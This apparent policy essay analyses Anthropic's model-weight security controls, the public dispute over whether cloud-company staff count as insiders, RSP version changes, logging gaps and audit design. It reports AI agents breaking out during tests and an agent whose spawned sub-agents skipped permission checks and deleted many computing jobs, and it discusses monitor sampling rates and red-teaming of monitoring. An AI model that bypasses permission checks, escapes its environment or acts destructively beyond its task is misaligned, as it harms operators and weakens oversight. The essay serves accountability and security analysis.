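Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website a non-binding plan from October 2024 that lists 17 groups of security measures. In August 2026 the company published a 186-page Risk Report with a shorter list of ten controls on its weights, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, sets out. The two lists compare as follows:

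| Subject | Plan of October 2024 | List of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Several people's authorisation, a stated reason and temporary access | Two people's approval |
| Credentials | A prompt on a hardware device before access | Hardware security keys, approved devices, and a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts |
| Outgoing data | No limit mentioned | Limits on bandwidth |
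| Separation | Clearance levels, and compartments for different types of asset | Separate network segments |
| Logs | Central storage, with manual and automated checks on access to weights | Central monitoring for unusual activity |
| Encryption keys | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row is the most surprising. Anthropic presumably encrypts its stored weights, but neither list shows whether the weights, logs and backups have separate wrapping keys, or how many people could destroy a key. Both lists mostly describe credentials and the machines people use them on.

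In its 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would take some less common measures. It would plant fake model weights to catch intruders, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, and regularly sweep its offices for surveillance equipment. The sweeps seem more sensible given the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

Two of the August controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. The cloud systems reject privileged operations from unapproved locations, even with a valid login. Hourly logins limit how long a stolen session lasts, though an hour is much longer than the 60 seconds RAND suggests for sensitive actions.

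According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and did not identify which six controls have them. A caveat might be trivial, or it might exempt a whole data centre. If the caveats are equally likely to apply to any six controls, the chance that neither two-person approval nor the bandwidth limits has one is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%. The list shows what kinds of control exist, but it is weak evidence that any particular control applies everywhere.

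The company was more open about the limits of these protections. It designed them to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. It said that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it makes distillation and other ways of copying a model harder.

### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

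In November 2025, people argued publicly about what Anthropic meant by an insider. The policy then in force, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 14 May 2025, set a security standard called ASL-3, after the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. The standard required models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. States that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten other groups with comparable resources.

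The policy divided insiders into two kinds. A "basic" insider had no access to systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" one had standing access or could request temporary access. The names are misleading because they refer to access rather than skill, so even a careless engineer who may log in to a serving machine counts as sophisticated. Anthropic promised controls against basic insiders only, which left out the employees best placed to steal the weights.

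Before 14 May, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company widened the exclusion in the month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Some critics suspected that the company couldn't meet the earlier version of the standard. Anthropic said it made the change because the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who could steal the weights added little risk.

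That reasoning doesn't account for what happens after a theft. The Llama leak showed that very many people can end up using a model's weights even if few could have stolen them.

In Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the critic Oliver Habryka approached the policy from another direction:

1. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, without an exception for the companies that host its models.
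2. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too, so the weights were probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could also alter the access records, or divert a new copy of the model to a different machine.
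4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights. Anthropic had itself helped to write a paper on what data centres would need to prevent this, and most of those measures weren't yet standard.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka didn't think the company was being especially reckless. He thought it had promised more than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied the ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May policy change dealt with the objection. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope. He thought it natural to call people at a partner company insiders if they had authorised access, and cited a US government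 definition of insider threats.

Habryka estimated that there would be 2,000 to 3,000 "sophisticated insiders" if the term included data-centre staff, whereas he and other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He then said he had taken the term to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around but still didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

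This concession brought back into scope technicians who can touch a server but have no permission to read the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls.

### How likely the scenario was

Karnofsky also doubted that large cloud companies have teams that steal from their partners. In an exchange that Habryka quotes, Max Hodak called the idea absurd because executives would risk prison and Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain.

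Habryka answered with a rough calculation, assuming that 30% of a company's value depends on having the best model, that stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The theft would then add 3% to the company's value on average, so in purely financial terms it pays unless getting caught would cost more than 30% of that value. The calculation leaves out prison, which is a large omission, and Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year at only about 6%.

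Another participant argued that physical access isn't enough. Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The memory attacks that researchers published that autumn support his point for the Intel and AMD machines they tested, but don't show that the same methods would work on every machine that runs Claude.

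Habryka had the better reading of the policy. Few people who saw "corporate espionage teams" on a list of attackers would guess that the term excluded the companies holding the weights. But whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether those companies could have extracted the weights, which outsiders could not check. Clinton also had a legitimate reason for saying little, since attackers would have learned from a detailed answer which partner was weakest.

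### What version 3.0 changed

Habryka asked Anthropic to add an exception for major cloud companies, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would press for a clearer policy and that so much specific detail was probably a bad idea. The rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February moved toward less specific detail.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it believes that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

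The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. For future models, Anthropic no longer lists required controls, which it found too rigid, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. The gap between its own plans and its recommendations is wide:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | What it recommends for the industry |
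|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's level 4 |
| Automate AI research, or greatly speed it up | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's level 4, with controls even on the chief executive |

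Anthropic says it can't commit by itself to the recommendation in the right-hand column. Its own plan for the most capable models relies heavily on logs. It calls the goal "eyes on everything" and would use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. This could catch an insider who works slowly, but only the recommendation includes controls that restrict even the most senior people in advance.

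The argument over Habryka's question about cloud companies remains unsettled. Version 3.4 refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests that some insiders aren't employees, but it doesn't define "insiders". According to ai.rud.is, the August Risk Report still covers corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic says that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. If such a regime existed and covered the cloud companies, the recommended standard would no longer require protection against theft by their executives, though a dishonest executive could still steal the weights.

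### Changes in the summer of 2026

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company described a push that began in April, before its models' break-ins during tests became known. It had:

- cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default
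- made internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate
- retired old configurations and some internal services that several systems shared
- increased monitoring of individual machines.

Retiring shared services reduces the risk that one failure will affect several systems at once, and it protects customer data as well as the model. If the other machines require authentication, an intruder on one machine can't get as far.

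Anthropic gave no figures for most of this, so "reducing" could mean going from 1,000 accounts to 900 or to ten. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic aimed to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, and almost two years later it was still cutting standing access. This doesn't prove that the plan failed, because the later statement covers more kinds of account and a much larger company. An outsider would need the number of accounts with such access at each date to judge whether it did.

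The company said it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped most work on new features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Such transfers, like the one reported at OpenAI in August, take engineers away from product work, so they are better evidence of intent than a promise, but outsiders can learn little from them about the result.

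Anthropic admitted that its effort had missed tests of its models, especially those run by other organisations. It had relied mainly on the test environment being set up correctly. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before every run that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to keep API keys outside the environment, so that an agent that escapes doesn't have them. Anthropic also plans an independent review with METR, a research group that tests AI models.

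### Records that Anthropic didn't have

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic is unusually candid about gaps in its logs. One employee, whose use of AI wasn't logged, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

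Another gap is that sampling can catch long campaigns but will probably miss a few isolated requests. Anthropic's monitors check every answer in some kinds of internal traffic, but only 0.2% of one broad category that involves tools. If each request is sampled independently, the monitors have an 86.5% chance of checking at least one of 1,000 suspicious requests. The chance is 2% for ten requests and 0.2% for a single request that fetches a data key. The KMS therefore has to check each key release itself.

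The longest gap involved contractors who rate the models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, their traffic ran without filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers received no warnings about any of the roughly 133 million exchanges. Developers should not let one setting disable both a control and its log.

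Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could review the chats afterward. A later automated search flagged 62 that weren't deliberate tests, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the company had already published a risk rating of "very low" that didn't account for the missing filters. Anthropic didn't know the filters were off, so its earlier report could be wrong without the company lying.

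The same article describes contractors who exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach Mythos Preview and other models. This may be the contractor case that the press reported in April. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the access, but it learned from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic now intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, and ai.rud.is predicts that this will upset customers who had chosen zero retention. The company says it caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or API keys only by comparing many requests over time. That is a good reason for the change, but customers who relied on having no logs to steal would lose that protection when using these models.

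### What the law adds

The European Union and California both give these frameworks legal weight, according to Stelling and colleagues. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria, though the public might not see it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The argument over "insiders" shows how hard this could be to decide. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise about two-person approval is easier to break than a promise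 of "appropriate" access controls.

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that separate compliance frameworks cover laws such as SB 53. California may therefore enforce a different document from the one that attracts public attention.

Legislators can also ask developers for information. Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about the 2026 incidents after the company replied to its first questions on 24 August. The letter says that Anthropic didn't fully explain which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that it had found every incident. Outsiders can't tell from the number of runs alone whether the review included the ones that might have gone wrong.

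### How an outsider could check without publishing the defences

An outsider can compare versions of a policy, count redactions and, as Habryka did, use public lists of cloud regions to work out where the weights probably are. None of this shows whether a control works. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought moderately better of the company after reading the August report, assuming the company hadn't left out the worst. That seems fair. Companies rarely invent embarrassing failures, so the report's admissions are more credible than its assurances.

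Anthropic has some legitimate reasons for its redactions. It says there are simple ways to disable part of its monitoring, and it withheld the details partly to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Someone from METR spent three weeks in February and March attacking this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The public learned that the monitoring had flaws without attackers learning how to exploit them.

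Anthropic's policy provides for several kinds of review, but they don't guarantee a test of how it manages its keys. Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for one at other times. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and would see almost everything, but the policy only requires them to have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, so they may know little about key management. About once a year, an outside party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

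At least 200 Anthropic employees can check the company's claims too, because they receive the Risk Report without redactions. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report. Anthropic then narrowed the group to protect sensitive details as the company grew. This follows the principle of least privilege, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a false statement.

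A useful audit of the weights would have to test the controls. The auditor could ask an engineer without approval to try to fetch a model, and ask an administrator to try to delete a log entry. They could also compare the KMS's records of released keys with the planned server starts. To check two-person approval, they could pick 60 past sessions at random and look for the second person's decision in each. If that decision were missing from 5% of sessions, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such session.

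The company could then publish who did the audit, when, which sites and cloud partners it covered, and how many serious problems remained open, without revealing where any weakness is. The list of sites matters most, because an auditor who visited only Anthropic's own offices could truthfully report that every control had passed without answering Habryka's question about the cloud companies.
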